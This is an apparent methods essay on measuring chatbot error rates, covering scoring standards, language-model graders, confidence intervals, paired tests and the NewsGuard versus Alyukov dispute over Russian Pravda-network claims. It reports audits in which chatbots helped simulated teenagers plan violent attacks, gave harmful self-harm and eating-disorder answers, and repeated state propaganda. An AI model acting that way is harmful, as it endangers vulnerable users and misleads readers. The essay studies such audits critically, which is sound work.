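The journalists were unusually well qualified to score the answers because they were judging how chatbots used their own employers' work. For example, ChatGPT said that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed. A BBC journalist knew that the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way, but an outsider might easily have missed the mistake.

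It also gave them an interest in the result, since a high failure rate helps the broadcasters' case for more control over their journalism. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

The EBU took some sensible precautions by hiding the chatbots' names, avoiding trick questions, and not penalizing answers for relying on other publishers. The conflict of interest also can't explain Gemini's missing links, because anyone can count them.

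It could matter more for borderline judgments. NOS objected when ChatGPT described "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because readers might think NOS itself was taking a side. That is a reasonable concern for a broadcaster with a duty to be impartial, but most readers would probably not feel misled. Journalists with no connection to the broadcasters could rate a sample of the same answers, which would show whether the original raters were harsher because of their employers' interests.

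### The same notes under two standards

A study of medical software shows how much a failure rate can change when only the scoring standard changes. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. To count the errors in these notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Two of the scribes even described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

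The researchers had a language model search the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 of its suggestions were important enough to review. Two models from different companies then checked each one, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so at all. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 confirmed errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

To find out how much the strict instruction mattered, the researchers took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suggested errors, and reviewed them again using the harsher of the two models. They changed only the instruction, which now told the model to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before signing the note. The results were:

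| Reviewer | Suggested errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Strict panel of models | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model alone, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other model alone, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Harsher model alone, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Switching from the strict instruction to the lenient one raised the share of flagged notes from 28% to 97%, with the same notes, evidence and model. The lenient instruction accepts suggested errors more readily, so it makes the scribes look worse. Even under the strict instruction, replacing one company's model with another's doubled the share of flagged notes.

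Fox and colleagues don't treat either end of the range as the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suggested errors that the strict panel had considered important but rejected. Without knowing about the rejections, the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine, so doctors may be closer to the lenient standard than to the strict one. However, the sample was small and included no trivial suggestions.

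The two instructions were deliberately very different, and the search had collected many debatable errors that could be scored differently under each. Changing a few words in a coding scheme is therefore unlikely to produce a 69-point swing. But the experiment shows that error rates are hard to compare between audits that used different standards, even when both report "errors".

The ranking also depended on which errors the researchers counted. The scribes might not have invented names, sexes and dates if the researchers had given them patient records. Excluding these errors lowered the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8% and changed which product looked worst.

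### A dispute over what counts as help

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of whether ten chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that two prompts in each conversation suggested the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for help. The researchers ran each combination twice, which gave 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all.

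Overall, the chatbots gave what CCDH called "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of answers. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reports that ChatGPT assisted 61% of the time. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 answers.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had counted publicly available information together with dangerous help, which is a fair description of their scoring. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), list maps of schools and political offices as actionable information, alongside advice on choosing and buying weapons. Anyone can find a map of a school, and parents often look for one.

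In its reply, CCDH points to the context of the requests. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers deliberately included clues to the user's intentions, such as racist language. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". He made a related argument in 2025 about CCDH's earlier study of ChatGPT and teenagers. Global News reported his view that chatbots are more insidious than search engines on dangerous topics, even though both provide much of the same information.

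A chatbot can take context into account. Gizmodo quotes a refusal in which Claude turned down a shopping question because of "the clear pattern of your questions" earlier in the conversation. A shop assistant who had just heard a customer talk about revenge would also be wrong to carry on as normal.

CCDH's figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often chatbots keep helping after a user hints at violence. It doesn't measure how much they add to an attacker's abilities, and OpenAI is right to resist that reading. ChatGPT's 61% corresponds to 44 of 72 answers. If, hypothetically, 30 of those contained only public maps and addresses, the rate for more dangerous help would be 14 in 72, or 19%.

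Raters could avoid the dispute by coding each answer separately for whether the chatbot responded to the warning signs and for how much its information would help an attacker. Auditors could also send the same requests without the opening prompts. A chatbot that provides a map either way has ignored the context, while one that refuses either way may just be reacting to a keyword.

Some of the published categories overlap. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its answers, or about 55 of 72, but refused in 49. At least six answers must have discouraged violence without counting as refusals, and whether those are successes depends on what else they contained.

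Gizmodo considered the test limited in scope and statistical rigor. With only 18 scenarios, small differences between chatbots mean little. But Perplexity always assisted, while Claude did so in at most 32% of answers, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The companies' other responses were about their chatbots rather than the codes. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test. Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers in its product.

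### Scoring by a language model

An auditor with 20,000 answers can't pay people to read them all. The usual alternative is to give a language model the question, the chatbot's answer, the evidence and the coding scheme, and ask it to assign a code and give a short reason. *Empowering Computing Education Researchers Through LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2025) recommends a version of this method for researchers who have more text than they could otherwise analyse.

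To check such a grader, two people should independently code a random sample of the answers, then settle their differences. The auditor compares the model's codes with the agreed codes and reports kappa, as well as the share of real failures the model catches and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. If the auditor then changes the model's instructions to improve the match, the auditor needs to test it again on a fresh sample, because the new instructions may suit only the first sample.

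The two simpler figures also allow a correction:

True failure rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers. If an imaginary chatbot, Alder, fails 10% of the time, the grader will flag 16% of its answers. If another, Birch, fails 30% of the time, the grader will flag 28%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20, and the formula corrects it. This works only if the grader makes mistakes equally often for both chatbots, so the human sample should include plenty of answers from each.

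The sample also has to include answers that the model passed. In the scribe study, clinicians examined 33 errors that the panel of models had confirmed and upheld 32 of them. They also judged that the 13 errors the panel had rejected were genuine. If they had checked only the confirmed errors, the panel would have seemed almost faultless.

Agreement between models is a weaker check than agreement with people. For *Developer AI Survey*, three models sorted survey answers from 989 Microsoft developers into themes and scored 0.911 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters. That is very high, but the three could still have made the same mistakes. On a harder task, models may not even agree with each other. The two strict reviewers in the scribe study gave the same verdict on 86.2% of the suggested errors, but both said no so often that they would have agreed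 on many by chance. Based on their confirmation rates in the smaller sample, chance agreement is about 76% and kappa is roughly 0.42.

Human codes aren't a perfect standard either. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people scored 220 emergency department notes twice, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When human raters disagree this much, a model can't be expected to match them. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues argue that agreement with human coders doesn't prove that a model codes well, and they instead had experts judge human and model codes without knowing which were which. This is a good idea when the codes involve a lot of interpretation, although the experts may disagree too.

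Models are best at checking what is written down. In the scribe study, the strict panel confirmed 32.2% of suggested errors about doses, which a model can compare with the transcript, but only 6.1% of suggested omissions. Confirming an omission requires judging what the note should have contained. The same weakness would matter in an audit of news answers, because a chatbot can mislead by leaving out one side of a dispute.

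Models may also merge categories that people keep separate. Fox and colleagues describe a British regulator's trial in which a model grading radiology summaries counted missing information as unsupported information, while radiologists saw these as different faults.

AI graders can also misjudge answers about recent events. A grader whose training ended before April 2025, without a search tool or reference answer, would probably have marked Copilot's claim that Francis was still Pope as correct. Auditors can prevent this by supplying the correct answer and the date with every question, but someone still has to establish what the correct answer was on that date.

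## Calculating and reporting the error rate

To calculate the error rate once raters have coded the answers, the auditor divides the number of failures by the number of answers. The denominator depends on whether the auditor includes answers that are neither right nor wrong because the chatbot refused or said it didn't know.

NewsGuard (2025) published the counts that show how much this matters. In June 2025 its analysts collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots, of which 94 repeated a false claim, 38 were non-responses and 198 debunked the claim. For July, NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gave 20%, 5% and 75%. Each month therefore has three possible error rates:

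| How non-responses count | June 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 132 of 330 (40%) | 25% |
| As acceptable answers | 94 of 330 (28%) | 20% |
| Not at all | 94 of 292 (32%) | 21% |

The first row is NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate". According to The Decoder, the company argues that chatbots that refused to answer "left users in the dark". That is fair when someone asks whether a story is true, but odd when someone requests a fake news report, because most people would want the chatbot to refuse. NewsGuard's written definition counts a bare "I cannot provide an answer to this question" as a non-response, so a chatbot that refused to write the report but didn't debunk the claim would apparently fail.

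The other two rows also have problems. If refusals count as acceptable, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. If the auditor leaves them out, each chatbot's refusals determine which questions count towards its score, which is why the cautious Claude 3 Haiku looked worse than GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

NewsGuard's rate either fell (from 49% to 35%) or rose (from 18% to 35%) in the year to August 2025, depending on which row is used. The simplest solution is to publish all three counts and let readers choose. The American anti-hate group ADL did something similar when it tested 17 open-source models, reporting separate rates for refusal, evasion and harmful content.

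Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Counting the 51 answers that the EBU left out as failures would raise its 45% to only 46%.

An auditor who pools results from several chatbots also has to decide which ones belong in the denominator. In the Canadian online harms audit, 145 of 420 test conversations ended with the chatbot supplying harmful content, a pooled rate of 35%. This rate doesn't describe any single product, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) warns in its technical brief that the figure blends very different systems. The published rates imply that ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 137 of the 145, so the pooled rate would have been much higher without Claude and Meta AI.

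### An interval for small audits

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate based on *n* independent answers is 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate)/n]. It works badly for small audits. For three failures in 30 answers, it gives 10% plus or minus 10.7 points, a range that starts below zero. For no failures in 30, it gives 0% plus or minus 0 points, even though 30 good answers don't prove that the chatbot never fails.

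In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often this kind of interval contains the true value. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind the usual margin.) They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

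One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every true rate *p* that would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning that the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The difference from the usual method is that Wilson calculates the standard error from *p* itself and not from the observed rate. Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

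[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed failure rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. For three failures in 30, the interval runs from 3% to 26%. It extends further above the observed 10% than below it because a chatbot with a true rate of 20% could easily fail only three times by chance, while one with a true rate of zero couldn't fail at all. Standard statistical software includes the formula.

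### Ranking ten chatbots on 30 prompts each

NewsGuard first published its scores with company names in September 2025, in a report that "ranks chatbots by performance". It said that after a year of audits its data on each company was "robust enough to draw conclusions".

The August 2025 scores for named chatbots come from 30 prompts per chatbot. Euronews (2025) describes ten false claims, each tested with three styles of prompt, and every percentage The Decoder printed corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 30. The Wilson intervals below treat the 30 answers as independent.

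| Chatbot | Repeated a false claim | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3% to 26% |
| Gemini | 5 of 30 (17%) | 7% to 34% |
| Copilot, Mistral | 11 of 30 each (37%) | 22% to 54% |
| ChatGPT, Meta AI | 12 of 30 each (40%) | 25% to 58% |
| Perplexity | 14 of 30 (47%) | 30% to 64% |
| Inflection | 17 of 30 (57%) | 39% to 73% |

The other two chatbots, Grok and You.com's assistant, must have failed about 20 times between them, because the average for all ten was 35%.

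Chatbots with adjacent scores in this table cannot be reliably told apart. Copilot and ChatGPT differ by a single answer, so their scores would have been equal if one analyst had coded one answer differently. The Decoder's article nevertheless calls ChatGPT and Perplexity "especially prone to errors" in a subheading, although Meta AI had the same score as ChatGPT and Inflection did worse than both. The Decoder also printed the scores to two decimal places, even though one answer changes a score by more than three points.

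Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so an interval for the gap itself is a better test. Claude's interval ends at 26% and ChatGPT's begins at 25%, but the gap is 30 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 49 points. By contrast, Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers.

Changes in one chatbot's score are just as uncertain. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reported that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year. If both audits used 30 prompts, the number of answers counted rose from two to five, and the interval for the change runs from about −7 to +28 percentage points.

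NewsGuard had the data for a far sounder ranking than a single month can support. Twelve monthly audits would give about 360 prompts for each chatbot, and a 40% failure rate over 360 independent prompts has a margin of error of only 5 points. The average would, however, cover several versions of each product.

### Shared claims

The 30 prompts aren't independent, because they concern only ten claims. A chatbot that has found a convincing fake article may repeat the story however the user asks about it. At the extreme, a chatbot would either fail all three prompts about a claim or pass all three. Claude's score would then be one failure in ten claims, and its interval would widen to between 2% and 40%.

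Real chatbots are less extreme than that, as Le Chat's very different results on innocent and malign prompts showed. Every chatbot also gets the same mix of prompt styles, so luck can't give one more malign prompts than another. But the test uses ten claims, which limits what it can show about false claims in general. Outsiders would need the results for each claim to calculate how large that limitation is.

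Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured how related questions affect the standard error on three common tests. One contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error barely half its true size. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true standard error was three times the one calculated that way. Auditors who translate their prompts should therefore report the number of original questions as well as the number of answers.

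The problem is worse for NewsGuard's overall average. The 35% comes from 300 answers, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points if the answers were independent. But each claim accounts for 30 of those answers, and many chatbots may repeat the same false claim. The Decoder reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated a Russian fabrication about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. If the correlation between answers about the same claim is only 0.1, the design effect roughly doubles the margin to nearly 11 points.

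### Finding the worst of many

If all ten chatbots had a true failure rate of 35%, the worst scorer would typically fail on 14 or 15 of its 30 prompts by chance alone. Perplexity's 14 failures are therefore no evidence that it is worse than average.

Inflection's 17 failures are not conclusive either. A given average chatbot has a 1.2% chance of failing at least 17 times, but with ten such chatbots, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰, or about 12%. The chance that the best of ten would fail three times or fewer is only 2%. The August data therefore provides stronger evidence against luck as the explanation for Claude's first place than for Inflection's last place, although most coverage of such rankings focuses on the bottom.

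A similar problem arises when a reader compares every chatbot with every other. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the reader should expect about two "significant" differences (45 × 0.05) even if all the chatbots perform equally well.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair must meet a threshold of 0.11%. Among the eight chatbots in the table, only the gap between Claude and Inflection passes. This correction will miss some real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports, instead of the chance of even one.

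An auditor who tries 45 comparisons needs one of these corrections, even if the report includes only the most striking result. Neither is necessary if the auditor named a single comparison before collecting any data.

### Did GPT-5 do worse than GPT-4o?

In October 2025 CCDH published *The Illusion of AI Safety*, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH researchers sent both models the same 120 prompts on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful answers (43%) and GPT-5 gave 63 (53%).

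MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarized this as "significantly more harmful responses". That may be a fair description of 11 extra answers in everyday English, but statisticians call a difference "significant" when chance can't easily explain it.

If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

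√(0.433 × 0.567/120 + 0.525 × 0.475/120) = 6.4 points

The difference is 9.2 points, with an interval from about −3 to +22, so GPT-5 might be slightly safer than GPT-4o on prompts like these, or much more dangerous. The finding is still useful because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, an auditor can also calculate the probability that one model is worse. If the auditor starts with no preference between the two, the totals imply about a 92% chance that GPT-5 fails more often.

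But the samples weren't independent, because both models got the same prompts. If some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, both models will tend to fail on the hard ones. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

McNemar's test does this by ignoring every prompt on which the two models had the same result. If the models were equally safe, the remaining prompts should split about evenly between those on which only GPT-5 failed and those on which only GPT-4o failed. GPT-5 had 11 more failures overall, so it must have had 11 more of these solo failures. The test squares that difference and divides by the number of prompts on which the models disagreed:

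(GPT-5 only − GPT-4o only)² / (GPT-5 only + GPT-4o only)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Two invented breakdowns, both consistent with the published totals, lead to opposite verdicts:

| | Models mostly fail on the same prompts | Models fail on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 50 | 27 |
| Only GPT-5 harmful | 13 | 36 |
| Only GPT-4o harmful | 2 | 25 |
| Neither harmful | 55 | 32 |
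| Test result | 121/15 = 8.1 | 121/61 = 2.0 |
| Interval for the difference | +3 to +15 points | −3 to +22 points |

The gap is statistically significant if the models disagreed on 31 prompts or fewer, or on 25 or fewer under a more exact version of the test. To apply either version, outsiders need a table with one row per prompt, showing whether each model's answer was harmful. Quinn gives only the totals, which fit either column.

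The truth is probably between the two columns. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from the same company. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from just above 0 to 18 points, so it would barely rule out no difference between the models.

A larger test would have helped more than any choice of formula. If GPT-5's true failure rate is 9 points higher, an unpaired comparison on 120 prompts has about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. To reach the conventional 80%, CCDH would have needed about 460 prompts, or about 230 if the results were paired and had a correlation of 0.5. This calculation, called a power analysis, requires only a rough guess at the failure rates, so an auditor can do it before writing any prompts.

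The difference may also depend on how CCDH coded partial answers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer it safely can, whereas older models either complied or refused. Quinn reports that GPT-5 often put warnings next to risky material. If the coding scheme has only two categories, a cautious partial answer can count as harmful when a refusal wouldn't. CCDH may be right to count such answers as failures, but a significance test can't show whether it is.

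The same study found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but whether it matters depends on what the chatbot offers to do next. An offer to find a counsellor is very different from an offer to write a stricter diet plan.

### When nothing goes wrong

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of *n* good answers in a row, to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after an audit with no failures. A convenient approximation is the rule of three:

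Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit. Even so, assuming the usual 30 prompts, the rule of three gives 3/30, so a true failure rate of 10% would have been plausible. The prompts covered only ten separate claims, and if we count claims instead of prompts, the data would be compatible with Perplexity falling for about a quarter of similar claims. A year later it failed on 14 of 30 prompts. That increase is far too large to be due to chance, but the product and the claims had both changed.

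In this rule, *n* is the number of different prompts if the claim is about similar prompts, and the number of runs if the claim is about a single prompt.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

When raters make mistakes at a known rate, the auditor can correct the total with the formula given earlier for AI graders. For example, if raters catch 90% of false claims and wrongly flag 5% of good answers, Claude's 10% would become (10 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 5.9%, and Inflection's 57% would become 61%.

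Rater error therefore matters most for the best chatbots. If the raters wrongly flagged 10% of good answers, all three of Claude's failures could be false alarms. Correcting for rater error also widens the gaps between chatbots, but it doesn't make the gaps more statistically significant, because it widens the intervals by the same factor. Uncertainty about the raters' error rates widens the intervals further.

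A related method, prediction-powered inference, combines a large set of machine-coded answers with a small sample that people have checked. Suppose a model flags 28% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 answers, people flag a share 5 percentage points higher than the model does. The estimate is 28 + 5 = 33%. If the people and the model disagree on 26 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 6.5 using the 200 human codes alone. The machine codes improve precision, but much less than 2,000 human codes would.

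### Official guidance and who follows it

Until recently, most advice on these calculations came from individual researchers. Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, along with the number of groups when questions are related. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends reporting paired differences. His methods rely on the central limit theorem, which is reasonable for tests with thousands of questions but, as Bowyer and colleagues argue, a poor default for an audit with 30 questions. In their simulations of small tests with related questions, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the grouping gave intervals of the right width.

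Governments began to publish guidance in 2026. In January the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2. Its last part covers how to analyse and report results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists third-party evaluators among the intended readers.

The February report by Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. These estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, then use both to predict the chance of a right answer. In a demonstration with 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. It relies on more assumptions, but it also helps identify possibly faulty questions by their unusual results.

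In July, ten governments' AI institutes published shared advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to:

- report standard errors or intervals
- use power analysis to choose the number of questions
- run each question several times
- check AI graders against human codes on a representative sample

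The advice suits most outside audits, but many fall outside the document's formal scope, which excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NewsGuard's malign prompts and CCDH's conversations with invented teenagers seem to be excluded. The Network also admits it doesn't know which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Counts and a Wilson interval are the obvious place for a small charity to start, because they cost nothing.

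Academic audits follow the guidance most closely. The Stanford comparison of apps and APIs gave a 95% interval for its main result. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and other conditions change chatbots' answers, used mixed models to account for repeated prompts. It also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory. Academic audits can still fall short, as when Stamatis and colleagues treated repeated answers as independent.

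Campaign groups and ratings companies are less consistent. The Canadian audit's brief includes its counts and a caution about its pooled figure. NewsGuard gave full counts for June 2025, which are enough to calculate a margin of error. But its September press release and its web page, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), give the 35% figure without one.

### A complete results sentence

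Most of what a reader needs fits into one long sentence. For the imaginary chatbot Alder, it could read:

> Between 3 and 7 March 2026, the free web version of Alder gave materially wrong answers to 36 of 300 questions, an error rate of 12% (95% Wilson interval for similar questions: 9% to 16%). It refused to answer another 15, and counting these as failures would raise the rate to 17%. The questions were drawn at random from British voter guides and asked once each, in English, from new accounts in Leeds. The chatbot was labelled "Alder 4" and had search on. Two raters judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them (kappa 0.81 before discussion).

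## Publishing the materials and repeating the audit

Anyone who doubts an audit's figure can check it in three ways, each of which needs different materials from the auditor.

Re-scoring means coding the saved answers again. It shows whether other raters reach the same figure, and it can be done years later because the saved answers don't change. To make re-scoring possible, the auditor has to publish every answer with its prompt and the code raters first gave it, the coding scheme, and the facts that raters checked the answers against.

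Re-running an audit means sending the same prompts to the same chatbots. This requires the exact wording of every prompt, including any follow-ups, along with the products, settings, places, dates and number of repeats. Re-running shows whether the failures are still there, but a different result may only mean that the chatbot has changed.

The last check tests the same claim with new prompts. The second team needs to know which users and questions the original prompts represented, how the auditor chose and wrote them, and how raters scored the answers. This is the best check on a general claim such as "chatbots often repeat Russian propaganda", because a result that depends on one list of prompts will disappear with another. It is the hardest check to interpret when the results differ, as a dispute over the propaganda claim shows.

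### 33% or 5%

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. Pravda is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems rather than people.

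NewsGuard took 15 false claims that the network had spread, wrote its usual innocent, leading and malign prompts for each, and collected 450 answers. Its percentages correspond to 151 answers that repeated the false claim, 217 that debunked it and 82 non-responses.

On 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues ran the one described in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They ran 13 prompts eight times each on four chatbots, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. In an opinion piece for Al Jazeera, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, the researchers compared their 5% directly with NewsGuard's 33%, but the two audits differed in at least four ways.

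Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) took only five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's report, which had disclosed five of its 15 claims and the wording of three of its 45 prompts. They phrased all five as yes-or-no questions (*Full list of prompts and an example of a request*). NewsGuard had asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots it tested accepted the false premise (Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine). The researchers instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it. They also told the chatbots to answer "yes" or "no", explain the answer and list their sources. Of the other eight prompts, three covered well-known stories that journalists had widely debunked, and five covered obscure claims that appeared only on Pravda sites.

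The change of wording could account for the whole gap. If the chatbots had failed on 5% of NewsGuard's innocent prompts, they would have had to fail on 48% of its leading and malign prompts to produce its overall figure. That is plausible, since Le Chat later failed on 14 of 20 leading and malign prompts. But when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said they had, which counts against this explanation. NewsGuard may have picked that example because it was striking. If it published separate rates for its three kinds of prompt, readers could tell whether wording explains the gap.

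Including the researchers' own prompts didn't lower the failure rate much. Even if all 21 failures had come from the five NewsGuard claims, the rate for those claims would have been 21 in 160, or 13%.

**Chatbots.** The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, while NewsGuard tested products under the same four names and six others. If this difference alone explained the gap, the four would have failed about 5% of the time in NewsGuard's test and the other six about 53%. That is unlikely, because in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini together failed 31% of the time, against 35% for all ten chatbots. But NewsGuard didn't publish the March scores for individual chatbots, so outsiders can't compare the two tests' results for just those four.

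The missing scores also make other people's re-runs hard to interpret. Durner (2025), in *Poisoning training data*, put the five disclosed questions to two OpenAI models and got good answers. This doesn't contradict NewsGuard's audit, because OpenAI's chatbot may have answered those questions well in March too. Durner also reports that in Washington Post tests in April, Copilot repeated the effigy story and ChatGPT rejected it.

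By late April, a chatbot that searched the web could find NewsGuard's own report explaining why the claims were false. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) put the failure rate on Pravda claims at 24%, counting non-responses as failures, down from 52% in March by the same definition. NewsGuard doesn't say whether it used the same claims both times, but a fall that large makes the date a plausible part of the explanation. The date can't explain the low rate on the five obscure claims, which the researchers chose because nobody had publicly debunked them.

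NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation even if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", whereas the researchers counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. If the proportions were the same in March 2025, leaving out the answers with disclaimers would lower the 33% figure to about 28%.

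Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, list 20 answers that cited Pravda and called the claim unverified or described "conflicting reports". Counting all of these as failures would raise the failure rate from 5% to about 10%. There may also have been hedged answers that didn't cite Pravda.

Under NewsGuard's rules, an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* therefore goes too far in one of its criticisms, that NewsGuard grouped claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation.

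The gap probably comes mainly from the prompts, partly from the dates and scoring, and only a little from the choice of chatbots. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, although it would be easy to do. A team could send NewsGuard's 45 prompts and the researchers' 13 to the same ten chatbots on the same day, then score all 580 answers under both coding schemes.

The two audits agreed much more closely on how often the chatbots cited Pravda. NewsGuard found links to Pravda's false stories in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and the researchers found links to its sites in 34 of 416 (8%).

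### Deliberate seeding or a lack of good sources

NewsGuard and its critics also disagree about why chatbots repeat these claims. NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with articles so that large language models (LLMs) absorb them. Alyukov and his colleagues blame data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot's search finds mostly unreliable ones.

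NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time, but this is weak evidence for grooming because the audit had no comparison group. NewsGuard's regular test on general news topics, *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found a similar rate of 30.9% for false claims in general.

The critics argue that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all sorts of questions, but they found links only in answers to narrow ones. However, Alyukov and colleagues show that all 34 links came from five combinations of chatbot and prompt, four involving Copilot and one involving Grok. On three prompts, Copilot cited Pravda in all eight runs. The 34 answers therefore provide little more evidence than five independent observations would.

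The two explanations are also compatible. An invented event begins as a data void, because reliable outlets don't report things that never happened. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine. Hansen didn't exist, but several chatbots repeated the story. Sadeghi, then NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, argues that propagandists exploit data voids on purpose.

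*LLMs grooming or data voids?* replies that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes everything. This makes careful targeting unlikely, but a network that republishes everything will still fill many voids.

People also use "grooming" both for propaganda entering a model's training data and for a chatbot finding propaganda during a web search. Links to Pravda articles are evidence of the second. Durner points out that some of the false stories were newer than the training data of the models he tested, so the models couldn't have learned them in training.

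An auditor could separate the possible causes by asking the same questions with search off, with search on, and with search on but Pravda's sites blocked. The May audit provided a rough version of the last test. Sadeghi reports that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the claims, and cited other Russian propaganda sites instead. This suggests that Pravda was often one of several sources for the claims, and that blocking it would achieve little.

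### What would count as a failed replication?

NewsGuard says in its methodology FAQ that if someone repeats an audit and gets different results, the differences are "evidence of how chatbots evolve in real time" and don't show that the audit was flawed. Results can change when new corrections appear or companies update their models, and a user's location, subscription and chat history can also affect the answer.

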